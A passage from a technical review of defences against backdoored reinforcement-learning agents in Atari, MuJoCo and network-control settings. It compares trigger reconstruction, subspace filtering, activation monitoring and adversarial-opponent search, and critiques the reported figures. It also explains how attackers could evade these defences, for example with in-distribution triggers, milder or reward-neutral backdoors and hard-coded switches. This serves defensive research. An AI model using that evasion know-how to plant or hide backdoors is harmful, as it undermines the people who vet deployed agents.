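$$\max_\Delta\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s+\Delta)\,Q(s+\Delta,a)\Big] - \lambda_1 R_1(\Delta) - \lambda_2 R_2(\Delta),$$

where $s$ ranges over the states that the agent visits in the clean environment. The sum inside the brackets is the agent's own estimate of how well it will do if it sees $s+\Delta$ instead of $s$. The two penalties are

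$$R_1(\Delta)=\sum_{i,j}|\Delta_{i,j}|,\qquad R_2(\Delta)=\sum_{i,j}(\Delta_{i+1,j}-\Delta_{i,j})^2+\sum_{i,j}(\Delta_{i,j+1}-\Delta_{i,j})^2.$$

$R_1$ keeps the change small, because attackers tend to use small triggers to avoid notice. $R_2$ is large when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, so it favours a solid patch over scattered dots. (The published formula has plus signs in front of the penalties, which would favour large, ragged patches unless the weights are negative.)

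BIRD draws each pixel change from a probability distribution over the range from −1 to 1, which includes every possible change for pixels between 0 and 1. A small network, $f_\theta$, takes the state as input and sets the shape of these distributions. BIRD samples many perturbations, scores them with the value network, and adjusts $f_\theta$ to make high-scoring perturbations more likely. The restored trigger consists of the means of the final distributions. Because the distributions depend on the state, the trigger can in principle move or change shape from one state to the next, which SHINE's single mask does not allow.

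This sampling method also avoids using the gradient of the value network. Chen and colleagues wanted to rule out perturbations that raise the value network's estimate without changing what the agent does. These are harder to find without the gradient, but the search still favours any perturbation with a high estimated value, so the next stage has to filter them out.

### Testing the restored trigger in the real game

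The buyer runs the agent in the clean environment, first normally and then with the restored trigger added at every step. If $\bar\eta(\pi)$ and $\bar\eta(\pi,\Delta)$ are the two average scores, the detection score is

$$\phi(\pi,\Delta)=\frac{\bar\eta(\pi,\Delta)-\bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{\max}},$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the maximum reward difference in the environment. BIRD flags the agent as backdoored if $\phi\le-0.9$, so the restored trigger has to destroy nearly all of the agent's performance. Chen and colleagues chose this strict threshold to avoid false alarms. They assume that the agents are well trained, and recommend a different threshold for mediocre ones.

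They argue that clean agents should pass the test easily, because a perturbation that a clean value network rates highly must either guide the agent towards better moves or have little effect. But a perturbation could also raise the estimate by making the game look better than it is. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, it could make the blocker seem to be lying on the ground. The runner's value estimate would rise, and the runner might then head straight into a blocker who was still standing. A clean agent could lose many games this way, and BIRD could mistake the perturbation for a trigger.

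This risk seems greater in the MuJoCo games than in Atari. A small patch of pixels can't easily fake a winning position, but in MuJoCo a few numbers describe the opponent's whole body, so changing them might fake one. The change could also produce a posture that no real opponent could adopt.

### Removing the backdoor

Chen and colleagues tried retraining the agent with the restored trigger present and the true rewards. The agent learned to cope with the restored trigger but often still failed when it saw the real one, because the two were not similar enough. Adding random noise to the restored trigger during training did not solve the problem.

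They then compared which neurons the two triggers activated, and found a large overlap among the most active ones. This suggested that the real and restored triggers reach the bad action by some of the same routes through the network. BIRD therefore picks the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the restored trigger, resets them to zero, and retrains the whole network:

$$\max_{\hat\pi}\;\eta(\hat\pi,\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big)\le\epsilon_1,$$

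where $\eta(\hat\pi,\Delta)$ is the retrained policy's true reward with the restored trigger present. The limit applies to clean states, where it pulls the agent back towards its original play after the reset. Chen and colleagues justify it with the same kind of bound as in SHINE, which cannot hold in that form for a fixed constant. This matters less here, though, because a buyer with a clean environment can simply measure whether ordinary play has suffered.

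The reset accounts for most of the benefit in two of the three scenarios tested without it. In the COMA scenario, the triggered team won 90.7% of its battles after the full procedure and 6.7% without the reset. In the Atari game Q*bert, the score was 12,694 with the reset and zero without it. The difference was smaller in You Shall Not Pass, with 46.7% after the full procedure and 29.5% without the reset.

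### The 2023 results

Chen and colleagues tested BIRD in nine main scenarios: untargeted TrojDRL attacks in four Atari games, MARNet attacks on QMIX and COMA teams, and BackdooRL attacks in three MuJoCo contests. In each scenario, they applied BIRD to five backdoored policies and averaged the scores over 1,000 games per policy. In the poisoned condition, the true trigger was present at every state. The recovery ratios below are calculated from their averages.

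| Scenario | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned, after BIRD | Clean, after BIRD | Ratio, BIRD | Ratio, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 269 | 320 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 543 | 529 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Q*bert | 13,488 | 150 | 12,694 | 13,389 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 1,686 | 1,741 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% | 6.5% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
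| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% | 1.3% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 28.9% | 11.2% | 25.1% | 27.2% | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.7% | 22.5% | 43.1% | 44.2% | 0.76 | −0.04 |

BIRD recovered at least 89% of the loss in every patch and team scenario, but only 76% to 83% in the opponent-action ones, partly because the treated agents played worse in general. In Run to Goal, for example, the treated agent won 43.1% of its games with the trigger and 44.2% without it, so the trigger had almost no effect, but the agent had become slightly worse at the game. In Breakout, the treated agent's score without the trigger rose, but the trigger still lowered its score by about 50 points.

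The fine-tuning baseline, which continued to train each agent in the clean environment, barely helped anywhere. This suggests that buyers can't rely on some extra clean training to remove a backdoor. But it is a weak comparison for BIRD because the trigger never appears in the clean environment, so the agent gets no feedback on how it behaves when triggered. SHINE's baseline, direct retraining in the poisoned environment, does provide that feedback. A better test of BIRD's trigger search would reset the same number of neurons and retrain with a random patch, to show how much the restored trigger adds.

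Another team, Vyas and colleagues, has since obtained similar results on patch attacks. Their TrojDRL agents scored 275 in Breakout and 548 in Space Invaders after BIRD was applied, close to the original 269 and 543. There is therefore fairly good evidence that BIRD works on ordinary patch triggers.

### Detection in You Shall Not Pass

To test detection, Chen and colleagues added five clean policies to the five backdoored ones in each scenario and asked BIRD to classify all ten. They report an F1 score,

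$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of backdoored policies caught, $FP$ the number of clean policies wrongly flagged and $FN$ the number of backdoored policies missed. A perfect detector scores 1. BIRD scored 1.000 in the COMA scenario and 0.909 in Q*bert, which corresponds to catching all five backdoored policies with one false alarm. In You Shall Not Pass it scored 0.667.

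A detector that flagged all ten policies would catch the five backdoored ones and raise five false alarms, for an F1 score of 10 / (10 + 5) = 0.667, the same score BIRD got in that game. BIRD could also have got this score by catching three backdoored policies with one false alarm, or four with three false alarms. Catching three with one false alarm would be somewhat informative, though BIRD would still have missed two of the five backdoored policies. All these possibilities include at least one false alarm, which the strict threshold was supposed to prevent.

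The threshold is hard to interpret in this game. The agents won 52.8% of their games in the clean environment, so if the detection score uses win rates on a scale from 0 to 1, it can't go below about −0.53, even if the restored trigger makes the agent lose every game. BIRD would then never flag anything and its F1 score would be zero, so Chen and colleagues must have used another scale, perhaps based on the simulator's more detailed rewards.

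If the scale were the agent's own clean score, the true trigger would give between −0.91 and −0.99 in the six patch and team scenarios, enough to cross the −0.9 threshold each time. In the opponent-action games it would give −0.69 in You Shall Not Pass, −0.61 in Sumo and −0.55 in Run to Goal. BIRD could flag these agents only if the restored trigger did more damage than the real one. That is possible, since BIRD adds the restored trigger at every step, but the fixed threshold still suits attacks that ruin an agent almost completely. A backdoor that made a driving agent fail one journey in three would be serious but might fall well short of the threshold.

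Chen and colleagues also tried detecting backdoors by the size of the restored trigger, a common approach in image classification. They report F1 scores of 0.571 in Q*bert, 0.347 in the COMA scenario and 0.263 in You Shall Not Pass, using the best threshold they could find for each. But a threshold that flags every policy would score 0.667 in all three, so these can't be the best achievable results. The last two figures also can't come from any single classification of ten policies, which suggests averaging. Compared with 0.667, BIRD's score is still clearly better in Q*bert and COMA, but no better in You Shall Not Pass.

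Chen and colleagues applied the removal step to all five backdoored policies in each scenario, so the recovery results don't account for missed detections. A buyer who treated only the flagged agents would leave the backdoors in the missed ones. The buyer could instead treat every agent, but the treated agents' clean win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell by 4.6 percentage points, and an agent without a backdoor might have a similar drop for no benefit.

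### Choosing how many neurons to reset

Chen and colleagues set the number of reset neurons for each policy by watching early retraining, but they don't specify which score they watched. If it was the score with the restored trigger, which a buyer could also see, the choice is part of the method. If it was the score under the true trigger, the recovery ratios are too optimistic. The description fits the first possibility better but doesn't rule out the second.

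Even on that reading, choosing how many neurons to reset takes some judgement, because no stated rule defines a good start to retraining. Two buyers with the same agent might reset different numbers. The range might also need to change for a much larger network, where 30 neurons would be a tiny fraction of the total. Chen and colleagues say that BIRD is insensitive to small variations in this number. If so, they could have fixed it at 20 for every policy. Repeating the nine scenarios with one fixed value would show whether the choice affects the results.

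### Variations and adaptive attacks

The tests with different patches, all in Space Invaders, show that removal works within this attack family. Agents treated with BIRD scored between 501 and 629 when the trigger present was a circle, a triangle, or a larger square. When the attacker had poisoned 20% or 40% of the training states instead of 10%, they scored 544 and 428. Chen and colleagues don't give the undefended scores for these variations, so we can't compare recovery ratios.

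Detection was a little less steady, with F1 scores from 0.833 to 1.0. There must have been no false alarms in the standard test, one with the circle and two with the 5 by 5 square, because no other split of ten policies gives those scores. The tests all used the same five clean policies, and BIRD judges each policy separately, so its verdict on a clean agent seems to vary from one run to the next, probably because its trigger search uses random sampling. A buyer could run BIRD several times and compare the results, but the published tests don't show how often the verdicts would agree.

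Chen and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. In one, the trigger changed its shape and position from state to state. Even after careful tuning, this attack was weak, lowering the agent's score only from 580 to 510, or to 445 in a targeted version. They argue that BIRD would cope with a stronger one because $f_\theta$ can produce a different patch for each state, but they had no strong attack to test this with. Yuan and colleagues had the same difficulty with moving triggers when they tested SHINE.

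The other attack targeted the neuron reset by keeping the network's weights small during training, so that no neurons would respond unusually strongly to the trigger. Before treatment, the agents scored 582 without the trigger and 170 with it. BIRD clearly still worked against this attack. It raised the triggered score to 512, a recovery ratio of 0.83, and the clean score fell only to 563.

Chen and colleagues give no detection result for this attack, and detection might have been the harder part. The trigger reduced these agents' scores by 71%, compared with 97% in the standard Space Invaders attack. If the restored trigger did about the same damage, the detection score would be around −0.71 and BIRD would classify the agent as clean. An attacker who accepted a milder effect might therefore avoid detection without hiding the trigger.

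### Attacks that the premise does not cover

BIRD's penalties favour small, solid patches. A faint trigger covering much of the screen, or one made of scattered pixels, would score badly on one or both penalties even if the value network gave it too high a value. Chen and colleagues mention testing watermarks, patterns spread thinly over an image, as future work.

A more basic problem is that BIRD needs the agent's value network, which the seller may not supply. An agent needs only its policy to play, so a seller could easily leave the value network out. A dishonest seller could also supply one from an agent without a backdoor. Chen and colleagues say their supplement discusses both cases, but their main results all use the backdoored agent's own value network. The buyer could train a new value network in the clean environment, but it would learn only from clean states and true rewards, so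 nothing in its training would lead it to overrate the trigger.

Reward-bounded attacks weaken the signal even when the original value network is available. In the analysis by Rathbun and colleagues, the bad move in a triggered state has a higher value than the best move in the same state without the trigger, but the difference is at most the range of single-step rewards divided by $\gamma$. That limit is about 1.01 if rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. An agent that earns 0.1 points per step has a value of about 10, so the trigger would raise its estimate by roughly a tenth at most. Other changes to the picture might easily raise it more, and BIRD would then recover one of those changes instead of the trigger.

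Rathbun and colleagues conclude that BIRD has shortcomings against such attacks, but the only defence they tested was an earlier one that filters observations. They also describe BIRD as working at test time, although it examines the agent beforehand. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), which introduces an attack that leaves rewards untouched, overstates the evidence by citing their work as showing that attackers can "easily" evade BIRD.

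*PNAct* (2025) raises a similar objection but doesn't test it. Its attack makes an agent violate safety limits, and the task counts those violations as costs separate from the reward. Because the attack doesn't poison the rewards, BIRD's search would have no inflated value to find. BIRD's detection score would also miss a backdoor that made the agent unsafe without lowering its reward.

BIRD failed most clearly on the backdoor that Vyas and colleagues added to agents after training, when the value network had already learned from unpoisoned rewards. After BIRD, the triggered agents averaged −19.9 in Pong and 16.9 in Breakout, compared with 20.0 and 275 for the TrojDRL agents that Vyas and colleagues treated with BIRD. In Space Invaders, the triggered agents averaged 263.5, compared with roughly 600 for a normal agent. We would expect these results if BIRD depends on poisoned rewards. But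 SHINE, which doesn't look for inflated values, failed on the same backdoor, so BIRD's reliance on inflated values may not be the only reason it failed.

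## Filtering observations through a clean subspace

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) places a filter between the game and the agent. The filter keeps only the kinds of variation that appear in clean play, so it should remove any patch that never appears there. Unlike the later defences SHINE and BIRD, this defence doesn't reconstruct the trigger or retrain the agent. The user needs a clean environment in which to collect observations, but doesn't need the agent's weights or value network, or any knowledge of how it was trained.

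### How the filter works

Write each observation as a list of $D$ numbers. An Atari agent usually sees the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, so $D$ is 28,224. The user runs the agent in the clean environment, collects observations $s_1,\dots,s_n$, and computes their mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance matrix

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(s_i-\hat\mu)(s_i-\hat\mu)^\top.$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions in which the observations vary, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. A singular value decomposition of the centred observations gives the same directions. The user keeps the $d$ directions with the most variance, as the columns of a matrix $U$. These directions span what Bharti and colleagues call the "safe subspace". The filter then replaces each new observation $s$ with the closest point in that subspace,

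$$\hat s=\hat\mu+UU^\top(s-\hat\mu).$$

This version, which adds the mean back at the end, comes from *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which reuses the filter to protect control programs in mobile phone networks. If an attacker adds a trigger $\Delta$ to the observation, the filter's output changes by $UU^\top\Delta$. That change is zero when $\Delta$ is perpendicular to every direction the filter keeps, so the agent sees what it would have seen without the trigger. The standard patch in Breakout meets this condition if the corner pixels it covers never change during clean play.

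### An example with three pixels

Take a game whose screen has three pixels: a front brick, a rear brick and a corner. A lit pixel has the value 1. The ball must break the front brick before it can reach the rear one, and the corner always stays dark. Clean play then contains three pictures, $(1,1,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,0)$. If they are equally common, the mean is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23,0)$ and

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&2&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

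The variance is 1/3 along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, 1/9 along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ and zero along $(0,0,1)$. A filter that keeps the first two directions leaves both brick pixels unchanged and sets the corner to 0.

A patch trigger that lights the corner turns $(1,1,0)$ into $(1,1,1)$. The filter removes the trigger by returning $(1,1,0)$. Suppose instead that the trigger is a missing rear brick behind an intact front one, $(1,0,0)$. This picture never occurs in clean play, but the filter returns it unchanged because each brick pixel varies in clean play. The subspace describes the directions in which clean observations vary, and it contains many combinations of values that never occur in clean play.

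Keeping fewer directions doesn't solve the problem. If the filter keeps only $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, it turns both the missing-brick trigger and the ordinary picture $(0,1,0)$ into $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23,0)$. This hides the trigger from the agent, but it also removes the information about which brick is missing.

*ORAN-DEFEND* measures how much of a trigger the filter removes by the fraction of the trigger's energy, or squared length, that lies outside the subspace. In the example with two directions kept, that fraction is 1 for the lit corner and 0 for the missing brick. *ORAN-DEFEND* also raises an alarm when the filter changes an observation by more than a set amount. The alarm could catch the lit corner but not the missing brick, because the filter doesn't change it.

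### The guarantee and its conditions

Bharti and colleagues prove that the filtered agent's expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, even when triggers are present, if the number of clean observations is of order

$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}.$$

The theorem's main condition is that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. It also requires triggered states to stay within a bounded range and the policy to be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the observation changes the action probabilities only slightly. The agent must also play well without the trigger, since the filter can't improve a poor policy.

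A rough argument explains the formula. The error in the estimated directions shrinks like $\sqrt{D/n}$, so a part of the trigger of about that size can remain after filtering. By the Lipschitz condition, this remnant shifts the action probabilities by a similar amount, $\delta$. A changed action can affect all later rewards, which are worth up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ if single rewards are at most 1, and the discounted game lasts about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The total loss is therefore around $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

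For Atari, with $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the user would need about 28,224 / (10⁻⁸ × 100), or 28 billion, observations, ignoring the constant factor. Published Atari tests used tens of thousands, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results, though it gives a good reason to expect the filter to work on suitable triggers.

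The filter also doesn't cover opponent-action attacks, where the trigger is part of the real game. Yuan and colleagues add that it works only for agents with discrete actions. The reason isn't obvious, since the projection never uses the actions.

### Triggers that look like normal scenery

A white square in the corner of Breakout doesn't resemble anything else in the game. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) argue that a careful attacker would choose a less conspicuous trigger. They study "in-distribution" triggers, which are ordinary parts of the scene arranged in a way that almost never occurs naturally. Their trigger in Breakout is a missing tile in the wall of bricks. The screen could show such a gap, but the rules of the game make it practically impossible. The attack otherwise followed TrojDRL.

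The filtered agent scored higher than its clean baseline when the trigger was the usual white square, but filtering brought no improvement against the missing tile, even when the researchers used 32,768 clean observations. They also varied how many directions the filter kept. At 20,000 directions, it removed the white square and preserved the agent's performance. The missing-tile trigger still worked at every setting, although the score rose slightly when the filter kept more than 25,000 directions. The largest setting was 28,000, which leaves little room for improvement because a filter that keeps all 28,224 directions changes nothing.

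Vyas and colleagues conclude that the guarantee may not hold for all realistic triggers. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, because a missing tile violates the theorem's main condition. In practice, users can't check this condition without knowing the trigger, whereas an attacker with a copy of the game can compute the subspace and choose a trigger inside it. Testing one trigger in one game can't establish how often this attack would succeed, but the three-pixel example suggests that suitable triggers are easy to find wherever the scenery changes during play.

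The filter was also slow. Vyas and colleagues report that it ran for several days, longer than the agent's training. In tests by Yu and colleagues, computing the subspace took only 0.93 hours and playing 1,000 games with the filter took 1.29 hours, but the same games took under 14 minutes without it.

### Looking for the trigger in the network's activations

Vyas and colleagues instead monitor the neurons of the policy network. A trigger that looks normal on the screen may still produce unusual activity inside the network, because the agent has learned to react to it.

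Vyas and colleagues tested this in LavaWorld, a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. A wall of lava with a safe gap crosses the grid, and another row of three lava squares appears elsewhere. Both change position in every game. The trigger is a cross formed by the row and the wall, which makes the backdoored agent walk into the lava. The researchers trained one normal and one backdoored agent with PPO, and each succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 games without the trigger. Many of the backdoored agent's neurons responded differently to the trigger than to the goal.

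To build the detector, the researchers recorded the usual range of each monitored neuron's activation over 10,000 clean games. During a new game, the detector counts the activations outside these ranges and flags the game if there are too many. The best version, which used the range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, caught 92% of the games with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, for an F1 score of 0.94.

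These results are promising for a trigger made of ordinary scenery, but 0.94 is probably higher than a real user would get. Vyas and colleagues tried nine sets of ranges with 80 thresholds each and reported the best combination. The ranges came from clean games only, but choosing the best combination required games with the trigger, which a user wouldn't have. False alarms would also be a problem if attacks were rare. If the trigger appeared in one game out of 1,000, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms for each correct one.

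The detector also only raises an alarm. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a person or another fallback, but they didn't measure whether the alarm comes before the agent reaches the lava. They didn't try the detector on the missing tile in Breakout either, so the filter and the detector haven't been tested on the same attack.

### Four scores for one filter

The filter's results depend heavily on who tests it, even with an ordinary patch in Breakout. Four later papers use it as a baseline for their own defences: SHINE, BIRD, BehaviorGuard (Yu and colleagues) and Plan2Cleanse (Chen, Chin and colleagues).

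| Test by | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned, filtered | Clean, filtered | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues (SHINE) | 22.33 | 16.40 | 2.5 | not given | −13.90 / 5.93 = −2.34 |
| Chen and colleagues (BIRD) | 298 | 8 | 140 | 142 | 132 / 290 = 0.46 |
| Yu and colleagues (BehaviorGuard) | 445.3 | 33.1 | 220.7 | 212.2 | 187.6 / 412.2 = 0.46 |
| Chen, Chin and colleagues (Plan2Cleanse) | 22.93 | 16.25 | 21.46 | 21.46 | 5.21 / 6.68 = 0.78 |

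The strength of the attack explains part of the spread, since the trigger lowered the agent's score by only 5.93 points in the SHINE test but by 290 in the BIRD test. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a targeted attack lowered the Breakout score to 33.1, but an untargeted attack lowered it only to 212.5. If the filter removed the patch completely, the filtered score should be about the same for both attacks. A filtered score of 220.7 for both would give a ratio of 0.46 for the targeted attack and 0.04 for the untargeted one.

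But a weak attack can't explain why the filtered agent scored just 2.5 in the SHINE test, which is 11% of its clean score. The figure was 47% in the BIRD test, 50% in the BehaviorGuard test and 94% in the Plan2Cleanse test.

Neither episode length nor the strength of the attack is likely to explain the gap between −2.34 and 0.78. Yuan and colleagues stopped games after 2,000 steps and Chen, Chin and colleagues after 550, but Chen, Chin and colleagues set their limit to match the scores in the SHINE paper, and the unfiltered agents in the two tests score almost the same, both with and without the trigger. The limits may even be nearly equivalent, because Atari software often repeats each action for four frames, in which case 2,000 frames would be 500 decisions. Longer games could still matter in the other two tests, because they give a slightly impaired agent more time to fall behind.

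The remaining possible explanations are the agents themselves and how each team set up the filter. Yuan and colleagues used the official code with its default settings, tried several cut-offs for the singular values and reported the best result, which should have favoured the filter. But they don't give the cut-offs or the number of directions kept, so every setting they tried may have removed too much of the picture. Chen, Chin and colleagues used a newer method to plant the patch, which may have helped their agent cope better with filtered images.

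The amount of clean data limits how many directions the filter can keep, because $n$ centred observations can vary in at most $n-1$ directions. Chen, Chin and colleagues used 12,000 clean steps, so their filter kept fewer than 12,000 directions, well below the 20,000 that worked for Vyas and colleagues, yet it had the best result of the four. Short games may need fewer directions, since the agent sees fewer arrangements of bricks, but a shortage of data alone clearly doesn't make the filter fail.

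In the BIRD and BehaviorGuard tests, the filter seems to have removed the trigger but made the agents play worse even without it. The filtered agents scored about the same with and without the trigger, which was about half what the unfiltered agents scored without it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the filter distorts clean observations. If so, a ratio of 0.46 mostly reflects that distortion, and better filter settings might raise it considerably.

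However, these two tests may not be independent. In both papers, the filtered agent's clean score is 47.7% of the original in Breakout, 39.0% in Space Invaders and 54.2% in Seaquest. The recovery ratios in those games, 0.455, 0.518 and 0.449, also agree to three decimal places, and BIRD's results match just as closely. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree this closely, especially since Chen and colleagues used an untargeted attack and Yu and colleagues a targeted one. Yu and colleagues may have rescaled the earlier results to fit their own agents' scores, but they don't mention doing so. Until someone repeats the test, it is safer to count the two ratios as one result.

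A different problem with the Plan2Cleanse figures is that the filter's scores are identical in the clean and poisoned games, including the standard deviations, for both Pong and Breakout. This could happen if the filter removed the patch exactly and both tests used the same random seeds, because the agent would then see the same images and play the same games. But BIRD's scores also match, even though a BIRD agent still sees the patch. The appendix gives the episode lengths and poisoning rates but doesn't explain the match. If Chen, Chin and colleagues ran these defences only in the clean game and entered each result twice, the ratio of 0.78 doesn't measure recovery from the trigger.

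## PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse: searching for trigger actions through play

A filter on observations can't remove a trigger that is part of the game, such as an opponent's movements. A defender with a copy of the game can instead play the opponent's side and look for moves that make the agent's performance collapse. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2023, uses this idea to detect opponent-action attacks. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues) searches for such moves in a different way and also tries to cover patch triggers.

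### Training an opponent to find the trigger

PolicyCleanse trains a probing opponent to make the suspect agent do badly. The suspect agent's network stays frozen, and the defender needs to see only its observations, actions and rewards. In each round, the probing opponent acts for $N$ steps and then stands still for 50 more while the agent plays on. The pause gives a triggered agent time to fail. When Guo, Li and colleagues compared triggered and normal agents, the difference in total reward became clear only after about 40 steps.

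If $r_t$ is the suspect agent's reward at step $t$, the probing opponent's weights $\theta$ solve

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^N B\Big],$$

where $B$ is 1,000 if the agent fails during the pause and −1,000 if it doesn't. PPO does the training. For humanoids, failing means falling over. For ants, it means an unusually low reward during the pause. Let $L$ be that reward with its sign reversed. The defender measures $L$ in 500 games against a motionless opponent and counts anything above

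$$T=\operatorname{med}(L)+4\times1.4826\times\operatorname{med}\big(|L-\operatorname{med}(L)|\big)$$

as a failure. The last factor, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of spread that a few extreme games barely affect, and 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation for normally distributed data.

This threshold could miss a backdoor if the trigger is an opponent standing still, as in the main BackdooRL experiments. All 500 reference games would contain the trigger, so the ant's failures would look normal. Guo, Li and colleagues gave each backdoored agent a random sequence of trigger movements, so their tests avoid the problem.

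The starting position can affect whether a backdoor fires, so the defender trains a separate probing opponent for each of many random seeds. The trigger detection success rate is the share of seeds that yield a trigger, and one success is enough to flag the agent.

To remove the backdoor, PolicyCleanse takes recorded games in which the agent failed. At each step, it looks for the action that would have earned the most reward from there. It then trains the agent to imitate a mixture of these corrected games and normal ones. This stage changes the agent's weights, so the defender needs access to them.

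### How hard the triggers were to find

Guo, Li and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each of four MuJoCo games and classified all of them correctly. The success rate per seed fell as low as 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids after 2,000 training iterations. Because one success is enough to flag an agent, a low rate mainly adds computing time. If the seeds were independent, 38 of them would give a 99% chance of catching an agent at the 11.6% rate. The same rule would magnify false alarms. A clean agent that produced a false trigger in one seed out of 1,000 would have a 39% chance of being flagged over 500 seeds, but PolicyCleanse found no triggers in the clean agents.

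Some of the backdoors were easy to trigger, though. Guo, Li and colleagues report that backdoored agents in Sumo often fell when the opponent did almost anything unusual, and that even an untrained probing opponent could trigger the backdoors. High detection rates in that game are therefore weak evidence of how well training the probing opponent works.

They also built an adaptive attack whose victims fail more slowly, and tested it on only one agent per game. It escaped detection in all four games, but it made victims fail less often, with a failure rate at least 19.6% below that of the standard attack. In three games, triggered agents failed barely more often than untriggered ones. The researchers conclude that an attacker would have little reason to use this attack, but acknowledge that someone might find a stronger one that also evades PolicyCleanse.

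A later paper by Guo and Huang, which has the same first author as PolicyCleanse, suggests a more serious weakness. They adapted PolicyCleanse to classify single time steps as triggered or normal and measured the AUROC, the probability that a random triggered step gets a higher score than a random normal one. The AUROC averaged 0.718 on ordinary backdoors but only 0.503, about the same as guessing, on backdoors made from a separate failing policy and a hard-coded switch.

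Guo and Huang explain this by saying that a hard-coded switch involves no learning, so optimisation-based methods have nothing to exploit. But PolicyCleanse never uses the suspect agent's gradients, so the explanation is incomplete. A more likely reason is that a learned backdoor also responds, perhaps weakly, to movements that resemble its trigger. The probing opponent can detect the small drop in reward and adjust its movements to increase it. With a hard-coded switch, the reward does not drop this way until the opponent happens to perform the whole trigger. If so, any reward-guided search, including the one in Plan2Cleanse, would have the same difficulty.

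### Replacing the opponent with tree search

Plan2Cleanse doesn't train a probing opponent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves, arranges them as a branching tree and spends more of its simulations on the branches that look promising. The score for a sequence of opponent actions $a_{1:T}$ is the reward it costs the suspect agent,

$$Q(a_{1:T})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(-r_t)\Big].$$

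A humanoid's action consists of 17 continuous numbers, so the search can't list every possible action. At each point in the tree, it records the actions it has tried. The Voronoi cell of a tried action is the set of actions closer to it than to any other tried action. With probability $\omega$, the search picks its next action at random from the whole range, and otherwise it picks one at random from the Voronoi cell of the best action so far.

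For example, suppose an action is a single number between 0 and 1, and the search has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The cell of 0.5 runs from 0.35 to 0.7. If 0.5 did the most damage, the next action will probably come from that interval, though the search still occasionally samples elsewhere. If the next action is 0.6, it splits the interval at 0.55, and later samples come mostly from the smaller area around whichever of 0.5 and 0.6 did more damage.

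After simulating an action, the search updates its value by

$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow -r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a').$$

Tree search often scores a sequence of actions by averaging over its continuations, but here the score comes from the continuation in which the agent loses the most reward. This suits the search for triggers, because a trigger may work only if one particular continuation follows. If the agent loses nothing in nine continuations and 10 points in a tenth, the average loss is 1 and the maximum is 10. The drawback is that a single chance mistake by the agent can make a harmless sequence look like a trigger.

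Plan2Cleanse therefore replays each candidate and accepts it only if it reliably causes a failure. A humanoid fails if it falls, which the program detects from a sudden drop in the humanoid's centre of mass. An ant's loss must pass an outlier test like the one in PolicyCleanse, except that the opponent in the reference games acts randomly instead of staying still. Chen, Chin and colleagues also ran the full procedure on clean agents and found no triggers under these rules.

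### Detection compared with random search

Chen, Chin and colleagues tested both versions of Run to Goal and a simulated mobile network. In the network, the suspect agent assigns phones to base stations and sets their power, and a malicious phone triggers the backdoor through the signals it sends. The researchers trained ten backdoored agents per environment and gave each method 500 seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The network agents fall into three groups by how often the trigger sets off the backdoor. The table gives average success rates per seed.

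| Backdoored agents | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Network, high response | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Network, moderate response | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Network, minimal response | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

The random-search column is probably the most useful part of this experiment, because the original PolicyCleanse tests had no random baseline. On Ant, random movements found a trigger almost as often as PolicyCleanse did, so that game provides almost no evidence that training a probing opponent helps. Random search's success rate of 0.586 over 1,000 episodes there means that roughly one random sequence in 1,100 sets off the backdoor. On Humanoid, only about one in 33,000 does, and both guided methods clearly beat random search.

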